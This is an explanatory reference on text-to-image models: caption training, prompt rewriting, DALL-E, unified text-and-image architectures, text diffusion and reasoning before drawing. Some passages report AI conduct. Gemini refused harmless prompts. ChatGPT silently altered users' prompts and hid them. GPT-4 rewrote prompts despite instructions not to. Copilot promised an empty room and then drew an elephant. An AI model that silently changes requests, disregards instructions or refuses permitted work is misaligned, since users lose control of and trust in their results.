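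Several captioning systems handle the text inside images separately from the rest of the scene. Alibaba's Z-Image uses a captioner that first transcribes all the text it can find and then describes the scene, which significantly improves the generator's own lettering, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era*. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) uses a separate text-recognition model to transcribe the text and passes the result to the captioner. For Qwen-Image, Alibaba had the captioner put watermarks, style and visible text into separate fields, so that the generator would not learn a watermark as part of an object's appearance.

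Web captions are still used, but less, since they may contain a name or a place that no captioner could work out from the pixels. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) scores how well each web caption matches its picture. If the score falls in a middle range, from 0.30 to 0.65, a model writes a better caption using both the web caption and the picture.

### Why long captions call for long prompts

A generator trained only on long captions handles short prompts badly. Zeng and colleagues measured this by training versions of one model on different mixtures of long and short captions. They tested each version on GenEval's short prompts, then on the same prompts after Qwen3-4B, a small language model, had expanded each into a paragraph. GenEval scores run from 0 to 1.

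| Long captions in training | Original short prompts | Prompts repeated 12 times | Prompts rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Pasting the same prompt in twelve times raised the score of the model trained on long captions from 0.17 to 0.49. Repetition adds no information, so much of the problem must have been prompt length. Rewriting also helped the model trained only on short captions, so length was not the only factor. Training on long captions and rewriting every prompt worked best, and Zeng and colleagues did both for their final generator.

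Betker and colleagues had used the same setup in 2023. They had GPT-4 expand the DrawBench prompts and gave the longer versions to all three generators, but GPT-V judged the images against the original prompts.

| Generator | Original prompts | Prompts expanded by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| SDXL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

DALL·E 3 gained far more from prompt expansion than the two older models, as one would expect if long prompts mainly help a generator trained on long captions. Expansion also spells out relationships that an image network might otherwise reverse. For example, *A bird scaring a scarecrow* became a scene in which a large bird swoops down and the scarecrow appears to tremble, which is harder to misread as a scarecrow scaring a bird.

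Rewriting prompts still improves results with current models. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 54.36 on the company's own benchmark with users' original requests and 62.17 when a language model trained for the purpose rewrote them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general chatbot model, as the rewriter, the score was 60.10, so most of the gain does not depend on special training. A rewriter can also work out details that the image network handles badly, such as how many objects a request implies. The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) extends this to web searches and reasoning before the system draws.

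### From a request to a picture

In *Now add a walrus* (Willison, 2023), the programmer Simon Willison recorded how ChatGPT rewrote an image request in October 2023. He asked for *A super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1*. ChatGPT turned this into four prompts, sent each to DALL·E 3 and returned four pictures. One prompt began *Photo of a refined pelican wearing a shiny gold monocle* and placed the bird on a railing, with racing cars blurring past and yachts in the harbour. The others asked for an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image.

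Willison had not mentioned gold, yachts or watercolour. The four styles came from OpenAI's hidden instructions to ChatGPT, which other users had extracted and Willison reproduced. By default, ChatGPT was supposed to write four captions "as diverse as possible", at least one or two of them for photos.

He asked for more pictures like the first one and then typed *Add a walrus*. ChatGPT wrote four new prompts, each with a pelican and a walrus side by side. One of the resulting pictures was exactly what he wanted. In another, the image network merged the two into a single animal with tusks, a monocle and pelican feathers for whiskers, although the prompt had clearly described two animals.

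### What the user cannot see

A rewriter must fill in whatever the request leaves open. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, though the request could equally mean that the cat wears it, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a "heartwarming style". Developers receive the revised prompt along with the picture, but their apps' users see it only if the developers choose to show it. In 2023, ChatGPT users could click on a picture to read its prompt, but the chatbot had hidden instructions not to list the prompts in its reply.

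In OpenAI's newer, longer guide, also titled *Image generation*, a chat model, GPT-6 Astra, still calls a separate image model as a tool. Developers can also send a prompt directly to the image model.

Some of the changes ChatGPT made to prompts in 2023 enforced policy. The instructions Willison reproduced told it to silently replace the names of public figures with generic descriptions, such as "politician" for a president, even if the user had asked it to leave the prompt unchanged. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) confirms that rewriting removed such names and made branded objects generic. By September 2026, the safeguards OpenAI listed for ChatGPT Images 2.5 were refusals and blocks, which users notice, unlike silent rewriting.

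Rewriting also changed who appeared in the pictures. In an early trial, the people DALL·E 3 drew were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to add more varied descriptions of people to prompts that did not say what the people looked like. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human traits to things that were not human. OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting may change a prompt's meaning and carry its own biases.

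### The elephant in the room

A request can go wrong when one model passes it to another. In March 2025 a commenter on Language Log's *Another elephant in the room* (2025) described asking Microsoft's Copilot for a room with no elephant and getting a room with a tiny one. After the commenter complained, Copilot returned an apology, a promise of a truly empty room and a picture with a larger elephant. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a user described asking for a room without a bear rug and getting a bear and a rug.

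The apology shows that the chat model could handle the negation. But if it then writes *a room with no elephants* for the image network, it passes on the word that tends to produce elephants. A good rewriter would describe bare walls and an empty floor and not mention elephants. Users can't tell which of the two models failed because they see only the conversation and the picture. Developers also have trouble telling. Lambert (2025), in *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality*, cites unwanted elephants as a problem that the gap between rewriter and generator made "much messier to pin down".

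### Google's pictures of historical figures

The best-known case of hidden adjustment is Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024 its image feature produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and seemed to refuse to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke", and the company had paused the feature by 22 February (Morris, 2024).

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the problem the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The feature ran on a separate image model, Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless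 prompts.

Raghavan did not say whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts, so the episode is firm evidence only of hidden adjustment. OpenAI's instructions show how rewriting could have the same result. Adding an ancestry to each person makes sense for *a teacher* but can produce historical errors for a soldier in the German army of 1943. OpenAI had told ChatGPT to keep such choices "grounded in reality", which leaves the language model to recognise the exceptions. Google's mistake came to light quickly because it was obvious in the pictures. A hidden change that produced plausible pictures might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

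### An experiment on rewriting

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewriting helps a person who already knows what the picture should look like, which benchmarks cannot show. In December 2023, they showed each of 1,893 people one of 15 target pictures and gave them at least ten tries at reproducing it with prompts. They randomly assigned each person to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, or DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts, and told nobody which they were using. Participants earned $4, and the 20% who came closest to their target earned an $8 bonus.

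To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures from it and averaged their CLIP similarity to the target. They also ran each person's prompts through the model that person had not used, to separate the effect of the better model from the effect of people writing differently for it. The table gives each group's gain over DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts | Model that drew the pictures | Gain in similarity |
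|---|---|---|
| By DALL-E 2 users | DALL·E 3 | 0.0084 |
| By DALL·E 3 users | DALL·E 3 | 0.0164 |
| By DALL·E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not significant) |
| By DALL·E 3 users, rewritten by GPT-4 | DALL·E 3 | 0.0069 |

The model itself accounted for about half of the improvement (0.0084 out of 0.0164). The rest came from people adapting to it, chiefly by writing prompts that were on average 24% longer than those of DALL-E 2 users. The extra detail helped little with the older model. Participants learned this by trial and error in less than half an hour, and there was no clear sign that the more skilled gained more from it.

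Rewriting erased 58% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote did about as well as if they had typed what DALL-E 2 users typed. Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

The result is limited evidence against rewriting. Invented details do the most harm when the task is to copy a given picture, and someone who wants any nice picture of a pelican may like the added yachts. The effects were also small, since the whole gain from DALL·E 3 was about 0.19 standard deviations. GPT-4 is an old model now, and newer models may rewrite prompts more faithfully. However, the researchers could only instruct GPT-4 to leave prompts alone in the group without rewriting, and it sometimes rewrote them anyway. If anything, this would make the measured loss too small.

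Developers have since tried to make rewriters more faithful to the user's request. *Lens* (2026) instructs its rewriter not to change any object, action or relationship that the user described, and to leave a prompt alone if it is already detailed enough. According to *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), many rewriters still invent details that depart from what the user meant, and a well-designed one should never do worse than passing the request on unchanged. These are design goals, and a rewriter that follows them still has to resolve ambiguities in the prompt, such as which person wears a scarf.

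A prompt rewriter could instead ask users what they want. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a system that shows users pictures to choose between, infers what they want from their choices, and writes the prompt. In a study with 128 people working on tasks of their own, participants rated the match with their intentions 19.8% higher and did not report more work.

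## Single models that produce both text and images

The unwanted elephant can appear when a chat model passes a request to a separate image network. A developer can avoid this step by training one network on text and pictures together. OpenAI tried this in 2021, before diffusion became the usual way to generate images. Its first DALL-E generated pictures in much the same way as GPT-3 generated sentences.

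### The first DALL-E

Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, described DALL-E, a transformer with 12 billion weights that treats a caption and its picture as a single sequence. Up to 256 text tokens come first, followed by 1,024 image tokens, and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To make a picture, the software supplies a caption and lets the network continue until it has produced all the image tokens.

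Raw pixels would make poor tokens. A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers, and a sequence that long needs an impractical amount of memory. Ramesh and colleagues also mention that, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, a network that predicts pixels can greatly lower its penalty by learning fine texture. This leaves less capacity for learning the shapes that make an object recognisable.

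They therefore began with an image tokenizer, a pair of networks that translates a picture into a short list of whole numbers and back. The encoder reduces the picture to a grid of 32 × 32 positions, one for every 8 × 8 pixels. At each position it scores the 8,192 entries of a codebook and picks the highest-scoring one. A cat in front of a wall might become 5120, 5120, 871, 3004 and so on, where entry 5120 roughly means pale plaster (the numbers are invented). The decoder turns the 1,024 entry numbers back into pixels. The sequence is 192 times shorter than the list of pixel values. A choice among 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, so the picture fits into 1,664 bytes, compared with 196,608 bytes for the original.

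The tokenizer is awkward to train because it must pick a single entry. Training makes tiny adjustments to the weights, and a tiny adjustment usually leaves the choice of entry unchanged, so there is no sign of whether it helped. Ramesh and colleagues let the network blend several entries at first and gradually sharpened the blend until one entry dominated. Then they froze the tokenizer and trained the transformer on 250 million captioned pictures from the internet.

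The transformer's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is the same as a language model's, averaged separately over the two kinds of token:

loss = 1/8 × (average of −ln P over text tokens) + 7/8 × (average of −ln P over image tokens)

If the average penalty were 4 for text and 6 for images, the loss would be 4 × 1/8 + 6 × 7/8 = 5.75. OpenAI gave images more weight because its goal was to generate them. DALL-E learned to predict captions only as a by-product, and it was not a chatbot with image generation added.

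On captions from the COCO photographs, human voters judged DALL-E's picture more realistic than that of an earlier generator, DF-GAN, 90% of the time, and a better match to the caption 93% of the time. The comparison somewhat favored DALL-E because it made 512 pictures for each caption and only the one CLIP scored highest was used. However, DF-GAN had trained on COCO's captions, while DALL-E had not. DALL-E could also put words on a neon sign, with varying reliability. It could draw a cat in the top half of a picture and a sketch of the same cat below without being trained specifically for that, much as GPT-3 could translate without being trained to.

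### Why most developers switched to diffusion

DALL-E's method needs far more computation for larger pictures. With the same tokenizer, a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels would need 128 × 128 = 16,384 tokens, and the network would have to run once per token. Attention would have to compare 268 million pairs of tokens, up from about 1 million. Even for its smaller pictures, DALL-E limited attention to reduce computation. Each image token could draw on the whole caption, but in any one layer only on some of the other image tokens, such as those in its own row or column. A diffusion transformer handles the larger picture as 4,096 patches and needs a few dozen passes.

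The tokenizer also loses detail. Ramesh and colleagues printed photographs next to versions that the tokenizer had encoded and decoded. In the decoded versions, the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a shopfront and thin lines in a drawing were sometimes missing or distorted. This damage happens before the transformer is involved, so a better transformer could not have repaired it. Latent diffusion also compresses pictures, but it keeps continuous numbers at each position instead of rounding them to the nearest entry on a list.

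In 2022, the year DALL-E 2 came out, Google built both a diffusion model, Imagen, and an autoregressive model, Parti. Diffusion generators, above all Stable Diffusion, became the widely used ones.

### Why some came back

Researchers have since reduced each of these weaknesses. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, describes a tokenizer trained as a generative adversarial network, in which a second network is trained to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones. The decoder then learns to add sharp, plausible detail that the codebook numbers do not contain. The same history covers MaskGIT, a transformer that does not have to work from left to right. It starts with every image token hidden, predicts them all at once, keeps its most confident predictions and repeats this for the rest, so it needs only a handful of passes.

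Another method, called VAR, first predicts a tiny, blurry version of the whole picture, then a series of finer grids, producing an entire grid in each pass. A third, MAR, drops the codebook and keeps each token as a list of continuous numbers, which a small diffusion network attached to the transformer generates.

Much of this work dates from 2024. The title of a 2024 paper on a model called LlamaGen, cited in *Autoregressive Visual Generation Needs a Prologue* (2026), says that an autoregressive model "beats diffusion". LlamaGen did so on ImageNet, where the prompt is only a category name, but it was much weaker when prompted with sentences. *GPT-ImgEval* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists a GenEval score of 0.32 for it, below the 0.43 of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

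Better tokenizers made a return possible, but the main motive was probably the success of chatbots. A company that already has a capable language model can add pictures to the model's training sequences, so that one network can process the conversation, the user's photographs and the new picture together. Developers of unified models have settled on three main designs.

### Image tokens predicted like words

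Chameleon, which Meta published in 2024, follows DALL-E's method most closely. Its tokenizer turns a picture of 512 × 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, and those entries join the ordinary words in a single vocabulary. Text and pictures can alternate in any order. The model may write a paragraph, produce a marker that opens a picture, then 1,024 image tokens and a closing marker, and carry on writing. There is one loss for everything:

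loss = average over all tokens of −ln P(token | all earlier tokens)

The training program can treat a patch of sky the same way as the word *sky*. However, Meta disabled image generation in the weights it released.

Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also dates from 2024 and extends the method to video. It uses 4,096 tokens for a picture of the same size, four times as many as Chameleon, which preserves more detail but requires more passes. Because one picture then has more tokens than many captions combined, its developers halved the weight of the loss on image tokens, whereas OpenAI had weighted DALL-E's loss towards pictures. After the common training, they tuned one version for generating pictures and another for conversation, which left two separate sets of weights rather than a single model that does everything.

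### One transformer that writes words and removes noise

Meta's Transfusion, also from 2024, keeps the single transformer but gives up the codebook. Text tokens are predicted in order as usual, while picture patches stay continuous and the network removes noise from them. The loss adds the two penalties from the first section of this reference together:

loss = (average of −ln P over text tokens) + λ × (average squared error of the noise estimates)

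The penalties in the earlier examples were 0.51 for the word *stove* and 0.025 for the two-pixel picture. With Meta's λ of 5, the total would be 0.51 + 5 × 0.025 = 0.635. Without the multiplier, the picture would contribute only about a twentieth of the total, and training would mostly improve the text.

The attention rules also differ between text and images. A word can draw only on what came before it, because the model learns by predicting the next word and would otherwise have access to the answer. The patches of one picture can all draw on one another, because the network removes noise from them together. Transfusion writes text one token at a time until it produces the marker that opens a picture. The software then appends a block of random noise and runs the transformer over it repeatedly until the picture is clean. The model then resumes writing, with the finished picture as part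 of its context.

Meta compared Transfusion with a Chameleon-style model and found that Transfusion produced better pictures with less than a third of the computation. Because the two models differed in little else, this is fairly direct evidence that rounding pictures to codebook entries lowers their quality and requires more computation.

ByteDance's BAGEL (2025) trains on the same pair of losses but has two sets of transformer weights, one for understanding and writing and one for removing noise. The two sets exchange information in every attention layer, much as text and image do in Stable Diffusion 3. BAGEL shows that a system can partly meet the same-model test. ByteDance distributes it as one model, and its image-generating half has access to everything its writing half computes, but different weights produce the words and the pictures.

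Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, released in September 2025, applies the Transfusion approach on a much larger scale. Tencent started from one of its own language models, which has 80 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion of them for any one token, and trained it to predict text and to denoise pictures. The model can write out its reasoning about a request before drawing and keep that reasoning in its context as it draws, so it doesn't need a separate model to rewrite the prompt.

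Tencent describes HunyuanImage 3.0 as working within an autoregressive framework, although it makes pictures by diffusion. Yan and colleagues likewise apply the label to Transfusion and to HiDream-I1, a diffusion generator that uses a language model as one of its text encoders. In this field, "autoregressive" often describes how a system handles language and is a poor guide to how it makes pictures.

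### A language model that hands over its internal states

The remaining design leaves the language model almost as it is and connects it to a separate diffusion network. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, described earlier, has a frozen vision-language model read the prompt and passes the vectors from its last layer to an image transformer. Only the image transformer learns, so there is no text penalty:

loss = average squared error of the predicted direction from noise to image

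For the two-pixel picture (0.8, −0.4) and the noise (−0.5, 1.0), the correct direction is the picture minus the noise, or (1.3, −1.4). If the network predicts (1.2, −1.2), it is off by 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss is again 0.025.

Qwen-Image's language model writes no text while the system makes a picture. In OmniGen2 (2025), from the Beijing Academy, the language model can both write text and guide image generation. This model, a small member of the same Qwen2.5-VL family, answers in text until it produces a special marker. A diffusion transformer then generates an image from the model's internal states for the entire conversation and compressed versions of any pictures the user supplied. The developers kept nearly all of the language model's weights frozen to preserve its existing skills.

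The part of OmniGen2 that processes requests was not trained to draw, although users see a single model that produces both text and images. This design saves work because a company can attach an image generator to a finished language model and replace either of them later. But the generator can use only the information in the language model's vectors. The same limit explains how Qwen-Image could fail to draw the answer to 3 − 2.

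### Does the design decide how well a model follows a prompt?

Yan and colleagues compiled GenEval scores for many of these models in April 2025.

| Model | How it makes pictures | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Codebook tokens in order | 0.39 |
| Emu3 (picture version) | Codebook tokens in order | 0.54 |
| Transfusion | Denoising in a shared transformer | 0.63 |
| DALL·E 3 | Diffusion with a separate text encoder | 0.67 |
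| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion with separate text encoders | 0.71 |
| Janus-Pro | Codebook tokens in order | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | Not fully disclosed | 0.84 |

Janus-Pro, a model with 7 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generates images in the same general way as Chameleon but scores twice as high on the GenEval benchmark. The models differ in size, training data and tuning, and these differences evidently affect GenEval scores more than the choice between codebook tokens and diffusion does. But an image with smeared fur and illegible shop signs can still pass GenEval's checks, so the benchmark would miss the main weakness of codebooks, which is the loss of fine detail.

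### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-4o

The commercial systems are harder to classify. In its March 2025 addendum, OpenAI describes GPT-4o image generation as "autoregressive" and "natively embedded", in contrast to DALL·E, and on the web page for the document it says the feature is "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. These are the company's only formal statements about the design, and they leave much of it unspecified, since almost the same description would fit Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0.

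The word "embedded" doesn't establish that the chat model itself makes the images. In the addendum's description of the safety checks, the "primary chat model" can decline to trigger image generation, and a further filter acts after "a call to the 4o image generation tool". So some form of the tool call that had connected ChatGPT to DALL·E 3 remained. The addendum is compatible with the tool running either the same network in a different mode or a copy that OpenAI trained further for pictures.

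A sample picture in the launch post, of a woman writing on a glass whiteboard, gives a more specific hint. The prompt, printed in English in OpenAI's *Vi presenterar bildgenerering med 4o* (2025), the Swedish edition of the post, specifies what she writes. Her text lists advantages and drawbacks of modelling text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer". The advantages include world knowledge, better lettering and a single phase of post-training for everything. The two drawbacks are "varying bit-rate across modalities" and "compute not adaptive", which presumably mean that a picture takes far more data than a sentence, and that an autoregressive network uses as much computation on a patch of empty sky as on a face. The proposed fixes are to compress the data and to combine the transformer with "a powerful decoder". A diagram in the corner runs from tokens through a transformer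 and then through diffusion to pixels.

This text comes from a demonstration picture, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, but it would be strange to write it for the launch of a system that worked differently.

### What outsiders inferred

Yan and colleagues tried to infer GPT-4o's design from its pictures and considered two candidates. In one, the model predicts successively finer grids, as VAR does, which would fit the way pictures seemed to sharpen on screen as ChatGPT made them. In the other, an autoregressive transformer produces intermediate tokens or vectors, and a diffusion network turns them into a picture.

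They generated 10,000 pictures with a generator of each kind, using the same GenEval prompts, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier consistently labeled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion output, which they called strong empirical evidence that GPT-4o uses a diffusion decoder.

The classifier test by Yan and colleagues does not settle how GPT-4o makes pictures. The classifier had only two labels, so it had to choose one of them even for a picture made in some third way, and the test did not include a model that predicts codebook tokens one by one, like Chameleon. Yan and colleagues also had to collect GPT-4o's pictures through ChatGPT's web page, because OpenAI did not yet offer developers access, so they were testing a complete product. They suspected that the product included a step that enlarges and sharpens pictures, since GPT-4o returned a sharp version of a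 blurry photograph when asked to leave it unchanged. If that step used diffusion, it could have left the traces that the classifier found, however the picture was first made.

Yan and colleagues' guess about how GPT-4o reads pictures has weaker support. They argue that GPT-4o probably does not use a codebook, because codebook tokenizers are good at reconstruction and GPT-4o could not reproduce a photograph exactly. But DALL-E's codebook tokenizer lost fur and lettering, so the same failure could equally be evidence for a codebook. They present this part as speculation and sketch four possible designs, all with a diffusion decoder.

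Others, including Interconnects, reached the same general account by guesswork. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, which labels its analysis as based on assumptions, treats Parti and LlamaGen as forerunners of the design, though their images were lower in quality.

OpenAI's prices provide another clue. Its page on the developer version, *GPT Image 1*, lists a price of $40 per million output image tokens, and 1.1, 4.2 or 16.7 cents for a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels, depending on the quality setting. If the price of a picture covers only its output tokens, those pictures contain about 275, 1,050 and 4,175 tokens. These figures are close to the 256, 1,024 and 4,096 positions in grids of 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64. At the lowest setting, each token would then represent nearly 4,000 pixels, and something after the transformer, which could be a diffusion decoder, would have to generate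 most of the fine detail. But OpenAI may count tokens for billing differently from the way the model uses them.

Together, the hints make a transformer followed by diffusion the most likely design for GPT-4o. They are not independent, though, because Yan and colleagues cite the whiteboard as support for their own result.

### GPT-Image-2 and its successors

OpenAI has disclosed less about its later image models. When it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, research lead Boyuan Chen described the architecture as "revamped from scratch" and declined to say whether it used diffusion or autoregression, according to Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*. What outsiders had worked out about GPT-4o may therefore not apply to this model. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that release nor the one for Images 2.5 covers the architecture.

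OpenAI's wording also changed. It calls GPT Image 1 "a natively multimodal language model", while *GPT-Image-2* describes the successor as an "image generation model". The change may be a marketing choice. Both pages list text as "input only", so even the model OpenAI calls a language model does not return text to developers.

In September 2026, OpenAI tested whether the Images 2.5 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The existing tests for this consist of questions for language models. The Images 2.5 models can handle written questions but reply only with images, so the testers had each model draw a picture containing a scratchpad with its reasoning and a final answer, then graded the answer. The models stayed below OpenAI's thresholds for high risk in both areas.

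In its current developer guide, OpenAI describes a setting for how much the image model "plans before rendering", separate from rendering quality. More planning helps with dense text and complicated layouts, but OpenAI warns that it can also introduce unwanted changes. The setting implies that deciding what goes into a picture is at least partly separate from producing it. OpenAI does not say in the guide whether the planning is done in words, image tokens or something else.

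The chat model still calls the image model as a tool, so as far as the documentation shows, a ChatGPT user in late 2026 is again talking to one model and receiving pictures from another. The image model seems to be much more like a language model than DALL·E 3 was. It may well share training with the chat models, or even derive from the same earlier model, but OpenAI has not published enough to settle that.

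### Google's Gemini image models

Google disclosed more about its first Gemini models than about its current ones. It wrote in its December 2023 technical report that Gemini could produce images natively using discrete image tokens, and cited DALL-E and Parti as precedents. Chameleon and Emu3 use the same design. Google did not offer Gemini's native image generation to the public at the time, and two months later its chatbot still relied on a separate model, Imagen 2, for images.

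Native image output reached developers in March 2025 with an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google has since released a series of Gemini image models. Their model cards trace them to the general Gemini models, as the one for Gemini 3 Pro Image does, without saying how the pictures are made. Google may still use image tokens from a codebook, may have added a diffusion decoder, or may have changed the method altogether. (Gemini Omni carries the same branding over to video with sound.)

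Unlike OpenAI's developer models, Gemini's image models can return text and pictures in the same reply, such as a recipe with an illustration after each step. One would expect this from a single model that produces both, but it isn't proof, because OmniGen2 can do the same with two networks.

### Diffusion models that write text

Language models can generate images one token at a time, and diffusion models can generate text. The noise that diffusion models add to images does not work well on words, because no word lies halfway between *kettle* and *stove*. Most text diffusion models therefore hide words and learn to restore them.

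LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights that researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group published in February 2025, trains in this way. The program takes a text, draws a random share t between 0 and 1, and hides roughly that share of the tokens. Take *The kettle is on the stove*, six tokens, with t = 0.5 and the words *kettle*, *on* and *stove* hidden. The network has to predict all three from the remaining words on both sides. Suppose that it gives the correct words probabilities of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.50. The penalties are 2.30, 0.36 and 0.69, which add up to 3.35. The loss divides this sum by t and by the length of the text:

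loss = 1 / (t × length) × (sum of −ln P over the hidden tokens)

Here that gives 3.35 / (0.5 × 6) = 1.12. Dividing by t keeps texts with few hidden words from counting too little.

To write an answer, LLaDA starts with a row of hidden tokens and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, hides the others again and predicts them again. MaskGIT had done much the same with image tokens three years earlier. The technique moved from pictures to language with few changes because a tokenizer turns a picture into entries from a codebook, so pictures, like text, become sequences of items from a fixed list.

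The repeated passes are necessary because words depend on one another. Suppose two hidden tokens could be *New York* or *Los Angeles*, with equal probability. A network that fills both positions in one pass gives *New* and *Los* 50% each in the first position, and *York* and *Angeles* 50% each in the second. If the software draws the two words independently, it gets *New Angeles* or *Los York* half the time. If it fixes one word and runs the network again, the network predicts the matching word. An autoregressive model avoids this problem by choosing one token at a time.

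Diffusion models can generate text faster because they can settle many tokens in each pass. The American start-up Inception Labs reported in 2025 that its Mercury Coder models could produce more than 1,000 tokens a second on a standard Nvidia chip. Stefano Ermon, one of its founders, had earlier helped develop diffusion models for images. Google showed an experimental model called Gemini Diffusion in May 2025 and reported a speed of 1,479 tokens a second. Larger models followed, including a version of LLaDA with 100 billion weights in late 2025.

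LLaDA performed about as well on common tests as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, which writes in order. It did better than GPT-4o when asked for the line that comes before a given line of a Chinese poem. LLaDA had learned to fill gaps using the text on either side, so it had more practice in working backwards than a model trained only to predict the next word.

Most large chatbots still write text in order, as far as their makers have disclosed. Text diffusion has practical drawbacks, including the need to choose an answer's length in advance or write it in fixed-length blocks. Models that produce both text and images now use several combinations of these methods. Chameleon predicts words and pictures in order, Transfusion predicts words in order and denoises pictures, and MMaDA, a research model from 2025, produces both by filling in hidden tokens.

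## Whether language ability carries over to images

OpenAI's and Google's image models are available in the same chat window as language models that can pass university exams and write working software, and may share some weights with them. A system's design does not determine how much of that ability carries over to its images. A single network can answer a question correctly in words and still fail to draw the answer, while a language model can get the right picture from a separate image model by giving it an exact description.

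### What a generator might gain

Lettering is the easiest gain to see. Earlier generators often invented words, whereas ChatGPT Images 2.0 gets about 99% of text right in any script, including Hindi and Bengali, according to a claim in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. A language model can help, since Stable Diffusion 3 spelled noticeably worse without T5, the language model it uses to encode prompts. But Alibaba's Z-Image improved its lettering by training on captions that transcribed the text in each picture, which doesn't require the generator to understand language better. Copying *OPEN* onto a shop sign is mostly a drawing skill, and spelling accuracy doesn't measure the language ability needed to compose a plausible menu for the shop.

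World knowledge matters when a request describes something without naming it. Niu and colleagues give the example of a flower that people commonly give on Mother's Day. A generator that can't work out that this means a carnation will draw an arbitrary flower. A correct picture is only weak evidence of reasoning, though, because a network trained on many pictures of carnations captioned *Mother's Day* could produce one by association.

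Planning matters most in diagrams and comic strips, whose parts have to agree. A sample picture in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) shows a chalkboard proof, in diagrams and algebra, that consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 add up to a perfect square (1 + 3 + 5 = 9). A network that draws without planning could easily make the diagrams and algebra contradict each other.

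### Thinking mode

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 with an instant mode for everyone and a thinking mode for paying subscribers. Thinking mode adds reasoning and tools, and it can search the web, produce up to eight images from one prompt and check its output before returning it. Google's Nano Banana Pro, the popular name for Gemini 3 Pro Image, already reasoned before drawing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*.

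Suppose someone asks for a poster of the solar system's five largest moons with their diameters. If the image network receives only that sentence, it has to come up with the names, figures and relative sizes while it draws. With thinking mode, the system can first look up the diameters, rank Ganymede (5,268 km) ahead of Titan (5,150 km) and Callisto (4,821 km), and decide where each moon and label should go. The image network still has to draw five discs of the right size, but it no longer has to supply the facts. Searching also helps with anything that happened after December 2025, the model's knowledge cutoff. For a set of eight pictures, the system can settle what a character looks like once and use the same description throughout.

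Within 12 hours of its release, Images 2.0 led the Image Arena, a ranking based on people's choices between pictures, by 242 points. On the scale such rankings normally use, a lead that size means winning about four in five comparisons against the second-place model. But OpenAI released a new image model and the reasoning together, so we can't tell from the lead how much the reasoning contributed.

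*Thinking in Pictures* (2026) isolates that contribution by running the same models with and without it. Each model drew answers to 200 problems that require reasoning, and a judge scored the pictures from 0 to 100 without knowing how the model had made them. The table gives the change in score compared with drawing straight away.

| Model | Writes out its reasoning first | Reviews its picture once | Reviews its picture twice |
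|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | +6.1 | +3.7 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | +7.4 | +7.0 | +9.4 |

BAGEL scored 33.6 without any help, and Gemini scored 59.1. Reasoning before drawing helped both by a similar amount, although the uncertainty is considerable (the interval for Gemini's gain runs from 2.8 to 12.0). It did not significantly help a system built around Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit. A second review made BAGEL's pictures worse than no review, presumably because a model that misjudges its own picture will "correct" things that were right. Self-checking therefore helps only if the model is good enough at judging pictures.

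### Exams answered in pixels

In September 2026, OpenAI tested its two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, on biology and cybersecurity, using the same questions and grading criteria as in its exams for language models. The testers graded only the final answer in each picture, not the drawn working. Neither model reached OpenAI's "High" level, which brings extra safeguards, in either subject.

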